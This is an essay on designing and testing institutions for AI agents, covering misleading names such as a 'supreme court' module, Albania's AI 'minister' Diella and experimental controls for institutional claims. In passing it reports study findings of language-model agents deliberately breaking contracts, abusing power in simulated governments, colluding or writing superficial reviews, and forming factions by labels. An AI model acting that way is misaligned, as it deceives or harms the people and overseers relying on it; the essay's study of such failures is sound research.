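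Ruan argues that developers build payment systems because these bring in money, and don't build constitutions or systems for monitoring values because these don't. On this account, the need for an institution is no reason to expect one, which is nearly the opposite of the mistake Elster complained about. But this also means we can't use the sixteen functions to explain why the existing software is there or to predict whether it will last.

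### Different solutions to one problem

Even if a society needs some function, it may not need any particular institution to perform it. Parsons distinguished institutions from their functions, so a stock market is an economic institution even when it has political effects. His former student Robert Merton developed the point in 1949 with the idea of functional alternatives, meaning different arrangements that can do the same job.

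Merton's best-known example was the political machine of American cities. The local party boss found jobs for new immigrants, brought food to poor families and helped people in trouble with the law, and they voted for his party in return. A public welfare office can do much of the same work. Merton warned that reformers who threw out the boss without providing a substitute were likely to fail, because people still needed the help. The boss and the welfare office were functional alternatives, but they were different institutions, and reformers wanted to replace the boss because of that difference.

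A checklist can also miss functional alternatives. The judiciary scores 0 because Ruan found no appeals, arbitration or record of precedents. But a marketplace could hold each payment until the buyer's agent confirms delivery, and refund it automatically after a week without confirmation. That would deal with many of the disputes that a small-claims court hears, but it doesn't look like a court, and Ruan's requirement of dedicated governance infrastructure might well exclude it. Ruan acknowledges that the checklist can similarly miss informal coordination, such as a developer who takes part in both ClawHub's governance and Moltbook's moderation. It would be more consistent with functionalism to look for the disputes first and then find out what happens to them.

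Scholars of comparative law have worked this way for decades. English law, for example, will not normally enforce a promise to make a gift unless the giver puts it in a formal document called a deed. German law requires a notary to record the promise. A lawyer would find little by searching German law for deeds and should ask instead how it protects people from rash generosity. *The Functional Method of Comparative Law* (Michaels, 2006) explains that function serves as the *tertium comparationis*, the common measure that makes a comparison possible. Institutions are comparable if they fulfil similar functions, even if their legal doctrines differ or one of them isn't a legal institution.

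Institutions can be comparable without being the same. For Michaels, functionally equivalent institutions are alike in one respect but differ in others, and a good comparison reports the differences too. For example, a German notary also advises both parties and is liable for mistakes, while an English deed does neither. Michaels considers the method good for understanding and criticising different laws but weak for deciding which is better, because a rule that does one job well may do another badly.

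Michaels also identifies at least seven concepts of function, which comparative lawyers tend to mix. In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, a thing's purpose is part of its nature. The sociologist Émile Durkheim broke with this by separating an institution's function from both its cause and its nature, and most later writers have followed him. Someone who argues that a module is a court because it settles disputes is relying on the Aristotelian view. On Durkheim's view, settling disputes doesn't determine what kind of thing the module is.

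Functional comparison can also help people design something new. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) considers scientific journals whose authors and reviewers are AI agents. Human journals get their reviews partly because researchers feel a professional duty to one another, and partly because papers take so long to write that reviewers can roughly keep up. Agents have no established professional duties and can produce papers very quickly. Törnberg therefore suggests that whoever runs the agents should earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. The credits would do the same job as professional duty, but agents might write superficial reviews or collude, so the journal might have to review the reviews.

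A designer who copied the human arrangement would have missed this. Törnberg points out that experiments have already put agents in the roles of author and reviewer, but that assigning the roles doesn't supply suitable rules. He also argues that principles drawn from human institutions remain hypotheses until someone tests them on populations of agents. When two arrangements face the same problem, the older one is worth studying, but the newer one may need a different solution.

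### Is a checklist enough?

Parsons's critics have long accused him of assuming that societies tend towards harmony. That assumption fits AI agents poorly, since some will lie or cheat if it pays. Ruan replies that the scheme is a specification of which institutions to build, not a prediction of how agents will behave. To make those institutions withstand cheating, designers need mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested participants do best by acting as the designer intends. Ruan argues that mechanism design also needs the scheme, since a designer without it might perfect the auctions but leave out an appeals process.

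This is a reasonable division of labour, and a checklist can be useful even if the theory behind it is wrong. But Ruan calls the scheme an interpretive aid rather than a claim that evidence could refute, and grants that other theories would produce other lists. If so, a yes in the table means that a designer has something to work with, and it can't be evidence that an institution exists. Yet Ruan also uses the scores to conclude that OpenClaw is not yet a social system, and to predict that ecosystems which grow without deliberate design will have fewer than a quarter of the indicators for politics and for values. A prediction needs a measure that people outside the theory could apply with the same results, and the treatment of MoltDAO and Moltbook suggests that the checklist isn't yet such a measure.

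It is also easier to assign an institution's functions than to give it authority. The companion paper *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) uses the same sixteen functions to design a society of agents on NetX's own blockchain, with more than sixty named institutional enterprises and a "Judicial DAO" for disputes. (A DAO is an organisation whose members govern it through votes and programs on a blockchain.) The design assigns somebody to every function, but Ruan concedes that further theory is needed to show when participants would have reason to accept what these bodies decide.

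Ruan offers a test for telling a real institution from what the April paper calls "superficial functional labeling". A dispute procedure counts as judicial only if it applies the same standards to every agent, decides dispassionately and keeps to the dispute at hand. This test is stricter than the scoring, and it would rule out a "court" that favoured agents with a high reputation. However, the judge that one company runs as a fixed step in its own program passes the test, even though its decisions give nobody a right. It applies the same limit to every agent, favours none and decides only whether the agent exceeded it.

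The judge that the three shops and the service set up by contract would pass for the same reasons. Its rulings are binding because of the signed terms, which a description of its job would not mention. Some knowledge of human courts does carry over to both judges, because both face a problem that courts have long faced. For instance, either judge can go wrong by trusting one side's records, so it will do better if it sees the agent's log as well as the service's. But a shop that knows only that a judge settles disputes can't infer that it may appeal, or that the service has to obey. The shop has to find out who can overturn a ruling and what happens if the service ignores one.

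## What harm does a misleading institutional name do?

A shop owner who hears that disputes go to a "supreme court" may never ask who can overturn its rulings, because the name suggests that nobody can. Computer scientists have worried about such names for half a century. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) objected to how AI researchers named the parts of their programs and proposed a test that works equally well on courts.

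### Wishful mnemonics and the renaming test

In programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds the reader what a piece of code is for. McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" for names that describe what the programmer would like the code to do rather than what it does, as Ireson-Paine explains in a summary also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, for example, assumes what they need to show. McDermott thought the researcher was the person most likely to be misled. His advice, which *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes by way of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, was to call the loop "G0034" and then try to convince somebody that G0034 does some part of understanding.

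Suppose the price service adds a module called the "supreme court agent", which reviews suspensions. An engineer who renames it G0034 could describe all of its code in four steps:

1. When a shop's agent objects to a suspension, the program sends G0034 both sides' logs and the first judge's finding.
2. G0034 passes them to the language model that the first judge also uses, with a page of instructions from the service's owner.
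3. The model returns "uphold" or "reverse", with a paragraph of explanation.
4. The program continues or lifts the suspension and saves the paragraph in a file.

The table compares this with what people expect of a supreme court.

| Expected feature | What G0034 provides |
|---|---|
| Review of a lower court | A second look at the first finding |
| Finality | No later step in the program, but the owner can edit the result or run the case again |
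| Independence | None: the owner writes the instructions and can change the model between cases |
| A hearing | Both logs, but no chance for the shop to argue or to answer the service |
| Reasons | A paragraph, with no check that it reflects what decided the case |
| Precedent | A file of old explanations that no later case uses |
| Binding force | The suspension ends, but the service can impose it again a minute later |

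The code provides the second look and fragments of some other features. Readers supply the rest from what they know about human courts.

The test can go wrong if it covers only the code, because a judge's authority may come from outside the code. In the version of the price service where the shops signed terms, the authority came from those terms. A fair list of what G0034 does must therefore include any contract or law that obliges people to follow its output.

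The programs McDermott discussed in 1976 were unaffected by their own names, but a language model whose instructions begin "You are the supreme court" may write more formally, or even decide differently, because its training data included many texts about supreme courts. An experiment on labels therefore has to separate the effect of changing the name in a diagram, which is only on what people believe about the module, from the effect of changing it in the instructions, which may alter what the module does.

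### Organisations that copy appearances

McDermott's researcher makes an honest mistake, but an organisation can also gain from a misleading name. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations often adopt departments and procedures because society expects them, whether or not they improve the work. A university, for instance, has to maintain the departments people expect, even if few students enrol in them. The expected structure brings legitimacy and money. To keep both, organisations often separate their formal structure from their daily work and avoid inspections that would reveal the gap.

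A company that sells AI agents can face the same incentive. If customers ask whether an independent body reviews the agents' decisions, a module called the "review board" lets the seller answer yes. The company will keep the name as long as it helps win contracts, even if everyone there knows that the module does very little.

In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews describe a similar pattern in governments, which they call "isomorphic mimicry". A state copies the outward form of successful institutions elsewhere, and this hides the fact that its own don't work. The term comes partly from biology, where a harmless snake can gain protection by looking like a venomous one. For example, a government might receive foreign aid for setting up an anti-corruption commission that has a good statute and a new office but never brings a case.

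The same paper warns against "premature load bearing", which means giving a new organisation work far beyond its abilities. The organisation fails and may lose the support it needed to improve. Calling a module a supreme court encourages this, because its owner may send it disputes over large contracts before anyone has checked that it can handle ten repeated requests.

The comparison has a limit, because mimicry is useful only when there is an audience. A company that uses a "court" inside its own pipeline and never mentions it to customers gains nothing from the appearance, and the name could mislead only the company's own engineers.

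### How a name can cause harm

Overseers may rely on a safeguard that doesn't exist. Suppose the first judge wrongly suspends ten agents in a month and all ten object. A reviewer that is right nine times in ten, and whose mistakes are independent of the first judge's, would lift about nine of the suspensions. If the reviewer is instead the same model as the first judge and reads the same file, it might repeat nine of the ten mistakes and lift only one suspension. A manager who expects the first result may stop paying an employee to check suspensions by hand, and the service could then treat agents worse than it did before it had a "supreme court".

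Some evidence suggests that models favour work like their own. Boer and Sileno cite a 2025 study of job applications by Xu, Li and Jiang, in which candidates were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted if they had written their CV with the same language model that the recruiter used. This advantage did not depend on their qualifications. The study supports the worry about a second judge that uses the same model as the first, but it doesn't show that managers trust such a judge because of its name.

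A name can also mislead the people who build the system. A designer who labels a component "court" may assume that it already provides appeals and independence, and never implement either. McDermott mocked a related habit among researchers, who would list the faults of a program's first version and then carry on as if they had written the second. A paper that calls its system a court throughout but leaves appeals to future work comes close to this. However, a missing feature doesn't prove that the name caused the omission. ClawHub, the registry of add-ons for OpenClaw agents, also had no appeals process, and the word "registry" doesn't imply one.

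Familiar names may also keep designers from considering unfamiliar solutions. The price service's dispute arose because automatic repeats counted as new requests. If every request carried a number, the service could recognise a repeat and count it once, which would prevent the dispute. Someone who had set out to build a court would probably have worked on a better hearing. This harm is especially hard to document because there is no record of designs that nobody thought of.

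A misleading name can also harm the people subject to the decisions. The word "court" suggests that the parties agreed to its authority or the law imposed it, and that each side had a fair chance to speak. A shop owner who reads "the court has ruled" may accept a loss they would complain about if the message said "our classifier put you over the limit". "Constitution" can mislead similarly, since it may refer to a founding agreement or to instructions that a company wrote alone.

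The name can also hide who is responsible. "The court decided" leaves out the people who chose the model, wrote its instructions and could have reversed the result. If the decision was bad, the shop needs to find those people, who may be content to let it keep disputing the decision with the module.

So far, only argument supports the claims about false trust, omitted features and neglected designs. The claims about borrowed legitimacy and hidden responsibility can be checked against a public case, but that case is about a government's use of AI rather than agents that govern one another.

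### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promoted a digital assistant called Diella to "minister". Diella had been answering questions on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. Rama promised that public tenders, the competitions for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). The plan was to transfer decisions about tenders to Diella gradually, according to IntelliNews's *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*.

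Rama then had a video shown in parliament in which an avatar in traditional dress said, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function". This is the functionalist view, and it didn't help Diella's case. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role and quoted an IT specialist who called it "just a chatbot".

The legal documents also gave Diella a much smaller role than the announcement did. DW reports that the president's decree appointing the 16-member cabinet did not list Diella, but made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, so Diella could not have had a vote in any case.

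Thirty-nine opposition lawmakers asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of two presidential decrees, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure without a legal basis. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the judges described Diella as an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. They held that the decrees had not appointed it to the cabinet and that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power.

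The court ruled that it couldn't review the decrees on the grounds the lawmakers had chosen. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports that the court did not confirm the appointment as constitutional. Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility, and that the government's presentation of Diella as a minister was more than a question of image.

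*Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes a passage showing that, under the ruling, the rules about who may become a minister and which other posts a minister may hold do not apply to Diella, because it is a program. Oddly, the lack of legal status that denies Diella a minister's powers also exempts it from the checks on a human minister.

Diella still has the title of minister. On 17 November 2026, Albania's public broadcaster announced that "Minister Diella" was presenting a new system of centralised procurement (Kalemi, *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, 2026). The planned job is narrower than originally promised. Technology will support each step while people make the decisions, according to the government media agency's account of the event, MIA's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* (2026).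 Diella will manage a virtual file for each business so that bidders no longer have to gather their documents every time, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*.

Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, which will work on particular procurement processes. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he says that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand, and that it will not be "closed off on Diella's screen". The software may well be useful, but under the renaming test it would be a document-management and procurement-support system.

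The case only partly supports the worry about responsibility. Legally, responsibility never moved to Diella. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court said that responsibility stays with the body or official that holds the power by law, and that technology is no excuse for avoiding it. A company that loses a tender would therefore have to challenge the official who awarded it. But a clear statement of this took more than a year and a constitutional case, and a bidder who hears only about an incorruptible minister may not know it.

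The evidence on legitimacy is mostly government promises and critics' reactions. One critic in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* objected to the idea that "the machine is perfect" and that people cannot go against its decisions. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created a second centre of attention, so that the opposition debated an avatar instead of the government's programme.

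The title also gives no information about the people behind the software. IntelliNews reported in *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* that prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director of the agency that developed Diella with breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organisation. The investigation was still under way, nobody had been indicted, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. Even so, anyone assessing the promise of incorruptible tenders would need to examine the agency as well as the program.

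### What the borrowed words are good for

McDermott's remedy has a drawback too, because a shop that loses a dispute won't know what it can ask of a module called G0034. If the module is called a court, the shop at least knows to ask about an appeal. Similarly, lawyers in Albania could object to Diella's title because "minister" is a legal term for someone who has a vote in cabinet and is responsible for decisions. They would have had weaker grounds for objecting if Rama had announced a new version of the procurement software.

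Boer and Sileno defend institutional vocabulary on similar grounds. They value formal models of beliefs, duties and norms because these specify an agent's behaviour in terms that people can understand, inspect and revise. Legal terms also raise questions that courts have often had to answer and that engineers may not think of.

The burden of proof is one of Boer and Sileno's examples. Suppose that neither log in the price-service dispute shows whether the ten extra requests were automatic repeats. An engineer would want a better log next time, but somebody has to decide this case. A lawyer would ask which side has to prove its claim. The agent keeps its three answers if the service has to prove that the agent broke the limit, but loses them if the agent has to prove that the requests were repeats. The service keeps the main log and could easily have marked the repeats, which is a good argument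 for placing the burden on the service.

Boer and Sileno also draw on Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's work on human reasoning. People tend to gather one-sided evidence for their own claims but are good at finding flaws in other people's. A trial uses both tendencies by letting each side argue for itself while someone else evaluates the arguments. Boer and Sileno conclude that a program that checks another program's work needs some independence from that program. They argue that if the checker shares the other program's model and sees exactly the same material, it will treat the work as its own and defend it.

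They recommend that the checker see only part of what the first program knew. This is compatible with the earlier point that a judge does better when it sees both sides' logs, if we separate evidence from opinion. G0034 should receive both logs and whatever the shop wants to say about them. It would probably do better if it didn't see the first judge's finding, at least until it had reached its own, and if it used a different model.

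Familiar designs also have an advantage. Boer and Sileno cite the economist Ronald Heiner, who argued that when a problem is much harder than an agent can handle, the agent often does better by following simple rules than by trying to work out the best action. There are many valid ways to conclude a sale, but a supermarket uses one routine, so everyone knows what to do at the till. A designer who replaces a familiar procedure with a cleverer one may lose some of this predictability. The numbered requests are still the better solution for the price service, because they remove the dispute without requiring the agents to learn anything complicated.

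These arguments support using institutional ideas in design, but they don't justify every institutional name. A metaphor guides design when each borrowed word leads someone to ask a question, such as whether a finding can be appealed, and somebody answers it from the code, the contracts or the records. "There is no appeal" is an acceptable answer, and it may be the right one for a company that owns all the agents. The metaphor has replaced design when the name is given as the answer, as when a shop asks how to challenge a finding and the service replies that it has a supreme court.

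Designers can therefore use the institution's name to think of questions about the system, refer to the system by McDermott's symbol while answering them, and choose the public name last. G0034 could accurately be called a "second automated check". The service could reasonably call it an appeal once shops can submit their own arguments to a reviewer whose decision the service's owner has agreed to follow.

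## How can an experiment separate a working institution from its name?

An experiment can show whether the steps that G0034 carries out improve any decision, which a list of the steps can't. But running the price service with and without its "supreme court" isn't enough, because adding the module also adds a call to a language model, a longer set of instructions and a second chance to notice a mistake. Any of these could improve the results even if the hearing itself did nothing.

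In *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026), the same agents with the same payoffs achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade under one set of trading rules and 56.4% under another. Showing that rules matter is easier than showing that a particular rule works for the reason its designer gives. To test the reason, *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) proposes running the same procedure twice, once with the information it relies on and once after making that information useless.

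### Breaking the signal

Han uses the term "signal" for the information that an institution relies on. An audit, for example, relies on being able to compare a report with the evidence. A mechanism-breaking control keeps the outward procedure but disables the signal.

Suppose the price service wants to know whether its judge does better when shops can submit their own logs. An engineer collects 100 old disputes whose correct outcomes are known. The judge decides them all from the service's log alone, then again with the shop's log added. The engineer then repeats both steps after swapping the shops' logs between disputes. The judge still reads two logs of the usual length and format, but one belongs to another case. These invented results show how many of the 100 disputes the judge gets right.

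| Shops' logs | Without the shop's log | With the shop's log | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Swapped between disputes | 60 | 70 | 10 |

Han's measure is the difference between the two gains:

Γ = τ⁺ − τ⁻

Here τ⁺ is the gain with a valid signal and τ⁻ is the gain with a broken one, so Γ is 30 − 10 = 20 points. The other 10 points must come from something besides the content of the logs, perhaps because the model reasons for longer when it has more to read. If the swapped logs had also produced a gain of 30, Γ would be zero, and the shops' evidence would have contributed nothing even though the decisions improved. Each row needs its own measurement without the shop's log because breaking a signal can also make the underlying task harder.

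Falsifying a signal is usually better than deleting it. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains that a model may do worse without information its prompts have always included, just because the new prompt looks unfamiliar. The paper's placebo therefore keeps every annotation in place and the prompt at the same length, but pairs the annotations with the wrong content. Swapping the shops' logs follows the same principle.

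A tribunal that relies on a broken signal can still seem to work if it is judged by its output of verdicts. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) describes a simulated mining settlement where saboteurs cut the mine's supports at night and a program called the "tribunal" later decides what caused each collapse. One of the tribunal's rules detects when a warning sign has suddenly become worse. The tribunal blamed an innocent party in 4 of 107 sabotage cases with this rule and in 44 without it. When the researchers corrupted the same signal in a further experiment, the tribunal issued as many verdicts as before and was just as decisive, and one indicator of its health improved.

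Han counts as an institution any external rules about who may report what, which reports count, how a shared record changes and how the final decision-maker sees that record. This includes a fact-checking routine inside one company's software. A positive Γ is evidence that a mechanism works as its designer claims. But Γ measures the quality of decisions and not whether anyone has to obey them, which matters for courts and legislatures. It could therefore be the same for the price service's judge with or without the signed terms.

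### When the rules help

Han's clearest result comes from a puzzle with 12 possible answers and 16 clue cards. Each card limits what the answer can be, but no single card is enough to determine it. Several copies of a small language model, the "workers", each write down the clues on their cards. A program checks each record against the card and puts the valid records into a shared table, and the model then chooses an answer.

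When four workers each held four different cards, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size) was right every time. Its accuracy was 58 percentage points higher than that of a 70-billion-parameter Llama (95% confidence interval 44 to 72). The larger model had the same cards and the same number of calls, but nothing combined all the clues for it.

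Han also tested versions that kept the workers and the table but covered fewer clues. When three workers had two cards each, they collected 36% of the decisive clues, and the model was right 26% of the time. When they had four cards each, they collected 76%, and the model was right 96% of the time. The benefit therefore came from collecting the clues, and the procedure helped little when it missed most of them.

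A second experiment compared two ways of checking evidence. Han altered one record so that it was still correctly formatted but misstated its card. One version of the system checked only the record's format, while the other compared the record with the card. Accuracy was 50 points higher (interval 30 to 70) with the content check than with the format check. Leaving the record unaltered gave accuracy only about 7 points higher than the content check, a difference that could be due to chance. A "court" that accepts any correctly formatted record as evidence is checking only the format.

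Familiar procedures can also fail when their assumptions don't hold. In another of Han's tasks, several reports repeated the same wrong clue. Voting, repeated sampling and debate all preserved the error, because the reports looked independent but weren't. Checking each report against the original record let the small model beat the large one by 68 points.

Other gains were weak or absent. A rule for keeping a shared record up to date had a Γ of 15, 15 and 30 points in three models, and only the 30-point result was clearly different from zero. In another test, auditing reports raised accuracy from 47% to 80%, but rewriting the accepted reports as an official shared record made no detectable difference.

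Han designed most of these tasks to produce one particular failure. This makes it easier to identify what a rule fixes, but it doesn't show how often the same failures occur in real agent systems.

### Penalties and checkability

Checkability is whether an inspection can establish that somebody broke a rule. It matters because an agent that weighs costs and benefits will discount a penalty it is unlikely to receive. The expected penalty is:

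chance of inspection × chance that an inspection proves the breach × size of the penalty

The price service's penalty of three answers outweighs the 2.5 that an agent can gain by breaking the limit, but only because the service counts every request. If it inspected only half the minutes and could prove 80% of the breaches it inspected, the expected penalty would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 3 = 1.2 answers, which is less than the gain. Raising the penalty to seven answers would bring the expected penalty to 2.8, enough to outweigh the gain again. But if inspections could never prove a breach, no penalty would be large enough.

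Han simulated reporters who could gain by misreporting what they had observed. Inspecting one report in ten raised the group's accuracy from 26.5% to 53.5%, which was 13.5 points better than giving the reporters more accurate private information without inspecting them. But when inspections could not identify a false report, sanctions had no effect at any of the four levels tested, and Han calls such a sanction "a declared norm, not an enforceable institution".

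The experiment's result was exactly zero because Han used the same random draws with and without the sanctions, and a sanction that never applies leaves a simulated run unchanged. The result therefore follows from the logic of the simulation and provides little evidence about how language models behave. A language model that reads about a fine might obey the rule even if nobody could impose the fine.

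Han also tried to study real models, but Llama and Mistral models reported honestly in all 2,400 decisions. An audit had no misreporting to deter, so Han did not expand the trial. By contrast, language-model customers in the contract games of *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) matched or beat a benchmark program, but only by often breaking their contracts. A preliminary analysis of their reasoning classed 93.6% of these breaches as deliberate. Researchers who want to test sanctions should first find a task where agents sometimes break the rule.

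Experimenters should also check who receives the penalties. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes a game in which agents contribute to a shared fund and can then pay to punish one another. Among agents running on models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, those that contributed more received more punishment. The punishment stage was copied from experiments on people, but here it could hardly discourage low contributions.

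### When a model can do the institution's work

Han also tested three more capable models in three settings: keeping a shared record current, deciding which expert to rely on, and handling reports from agents with their own interests. DeepSeek V3.2 still gained much more from valid rules than from broken ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained somewhat less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a Γ of zero in all three settings. Han attributes this to Claude's ability to work out the information the rules would have provided from the raw information. Each result comes from only ten paired trials.

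A Γ of zero can therefore mean that an institution doesn't work or that a particular agent doesn't need it. The agent's scores without the institution help to distinguish these cases. If the agent does well without the institution, but worse when the signal is broken, it is probably using the signal on its own.

Institutions that only organise information may become unnecessary as models improve. But even a very capable model can't use a clue that nobody gives it, and one shop's agent can't oblige another shop to accept its conclusions, however good its reasoning.

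### Changing only the names

Han's controls break signals but leave the names unchanged. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026) tried removing some names in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*. They had agents play government bodies, such as a treasury or a parliament, in simulations with three forms of government labelled "communist", "socialist" and "US federal". These were simplified templates, not models of real countries, and they differed in how concentrated executive power was, who provided oversight and how the economy worked.

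A separate language model checked 28,112 transcript segments for abuses of power. A run counted as a governance failure if at least one segment met the threshold. The table gives the number of failed runs for three of the six models.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7 of 8 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

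Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the form of government mattered more than the choice of model, except where a model failed almost every time. The samples are too small to show much about particular differences. For GPT-5 mini, for example, the 95% interval is 7% to 65% under the socialist template and 43% to 95% under the federal one. GPT-5 mini failed most often under the communist template, while Claude failed most often under the federal one. The templates also had different numbers of agents, so it is hard to tell which feature of a government caused its result.

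To test whether the political words caused the failures, the researchers removed the three regime names from the prompts and reran GPT-5 mini. They report "the same broad integrity-failure pattern". This suggests that the regime names alone didn't cause the failures, but the researchers give no figures and tested only one model. They also describe removing only the regime names, so an agent called "Politburo" or "Gosplan" could still infer which system it was in.

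Names can influence the judge as well as the agents. People checked 200 of the judge's decisions, but the paper is inconsistent about whether these reviewers could see the regime's name. A stricter test would also replace the names of the offices and hide all the names from whoever scores the results.

Other experiments have found that changing a few words can have large effects. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* that three larger open models nearly always cooperated when the options were called "Cooperate" and "Defect". When the options were called "Circle" and "Square", the models cooperated only 36% to 52% of the time, although the incentives were the same.

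Renaming doesn't always have such an effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) renamed a group with sanctions "Accountable" and a group without them "Independent", and recast the game as a community project. The main behaviour of the two models it tested did not change significantly. An experimenter can't assume that a name does or doesn't matter without testing it on the models in question.

### Labels that create factions

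The strongest evidence that labels matter comes from a study of teamwork, *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026). The study put 9 to 25 agents from up to five families of open models into groups. In one game, the agents had to agree on a leader. In another, called Exclusion, they voted in repeated rounds on whom to remove. Each agent also sent a message to two others every round. Each group succeeded or failed together, so no agent gained by favouring others of the same family.

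The researchers varied what the agents knew about one another. Some groups saw no labels, some saw every agent's true model family, some saw shuffled family names, and some saw colours instead of family names. They ran each configuration 50 times and recorded which agents adopted one another's choices. They then scored how closely the resulting clusters matched the labels, where a score near 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. These are the scores for Exclusion with 12 agents, three from each of four families.

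| What the agents saw | Match with the visible labels | Match with the true model families |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 0.05 |
| True family names | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Shuffled family names | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Shuffled colours | 0.75 | −0.01 |

Agents split into factions in all 24 experiments with true or shuffled family names, and in none of the 12 without labels. Shuffling the names is a control because it breaks the link between an agent's name and how it reasons. If the agents had used the names to find others that reasoned the same way, shuffling should have ended the factions. Instead, the agents still formed factions by the false names, and also by colours that carried no information about the models' abilities or reputation.

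The labels also made the groups less effective. On average, groups with true family labels needed 30% more rounds and 55% more text to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. The effect also appeared when groups answered difficult science questions and elected a leader whose answer would count. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from the agents but keeping a record of the labels in the program that coordinates them.

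A name can change what agents do without creating an institution, as it did in a study of agent factions that were given no rules, offices or powers. The study used fairly small open models in games that required agreement, and its labels named groups of agents, so it doesn't show that calling a module a "court" would have a similar effect, but it is a good reason to check.

### Five tests

These experiments suggest a sequence of five tests for any claim that AI agents have a working institution. The table applies them to the price service's judge and its limit of 20 requests.

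| Test | What to change | What to keep | What to expect if the institution works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename | Replace "court", "judge" and "fine" with neutral words | Rules, payoffs and evidence | Much the same decisions and behaviour |
| Break the signal | Swap the logs between disputes | Procedure and length of the prompts | Most of the gain in accuracy disappears |
| Raise the reward for defection | Make extra answers more valuable | Inspections and penalties | Agents keep to the limit until the reward exceeds the expected penalty |
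| Replace the agents | Bring in new models with no memories | Rules and records | Earlier rulings and duties stay in force |
| Remove the consequences | Stop applying the penalties | Rules, hearings and findings | More breaches, unless something else supports the rule |

Renaming comes first because it is easy to do and because a strong effect would complicate the other tests. It needs a control, since models often react to changes in wording that have nothing to do with institutions. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports that changing only the format of the agents' character descriptions lowered cooperation by 76 points. An experimenter should therefore also try prompts that keep the word "court" but change other wording. An effect from the name alone isn't necessarily a fault, since people behave differently in court partly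 because they know it is a court. But a designer should know how much of the result depends on the word, because another model may react to it differently.

Raising the reward may change agents' behaviour simply because the numbers are larger. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026; a different Han) found that multiplying every payoff by the same number changed cooperation in all five models tested, even though the incentives stayed the same. Grok 4.20 cooperated between 27% and 91% of the time, depending on the scale. The price service would therefore need a comparison in which the penalty rises along with the value of extra answers. If agents break the limit more often only when the penalty stays the same, they are probably responding to the incentive. If they do so in both versions, they may just be responding to larger numbers.

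The experimenter should show the payoffs in every version of the experiment. In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to realistic scenarios made several models choose the best outcome for everyone 15 to 30 points less often, while other models hardly changed.

Marsden and colleagues ran the most thorough replacement test. They reset the minds of their settlement's AI agents mid-task and, in other runs, replaced the agents with a language model that had no lasting memory. The settlement's central ledger restored the agents' duties from its own records and never accepted the same work twice. When the researchers planted a false belief in some of the original agents, the ledger rejected all 5,455 invalid actions that followed.

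Marsden and colleagues argue that the ledger needed testing even though it was designed to refuse invalid actions, just as engineers test databases under load even though they design them to stay consistent. They acknowledge that not every property faced such a test. The language model claimed to have completed 2,581 tasks, and every claim was true, so the ledger never had to reject a false one. Nor was any agent rewarded for finding a way around the ledger. A stronger experiment would replace the agents and raise the reward for defection at the same time.

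An experiment can stop enforcing a rule partway through to test whether anything besides enforcement supports it. *PAVE* (2026) notes that the earlier studies it reviews of sanctions among language-model agents did not examine compliance after such a change. If agents still obey, the experiment has not yet shown why, because shared expectations, incentives and imitation can all produce the same cooperation, as Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) point out in *Behavior is Not Enough*. They privately asked agents what others usually contributed to a common fund and what contribution was acceptable. The answers helped to predict how agents would change their contributions, but asking the questions also raised contributions in all four models. An experiment that uses such questions therefore needs a comparison group that isn't asked them.

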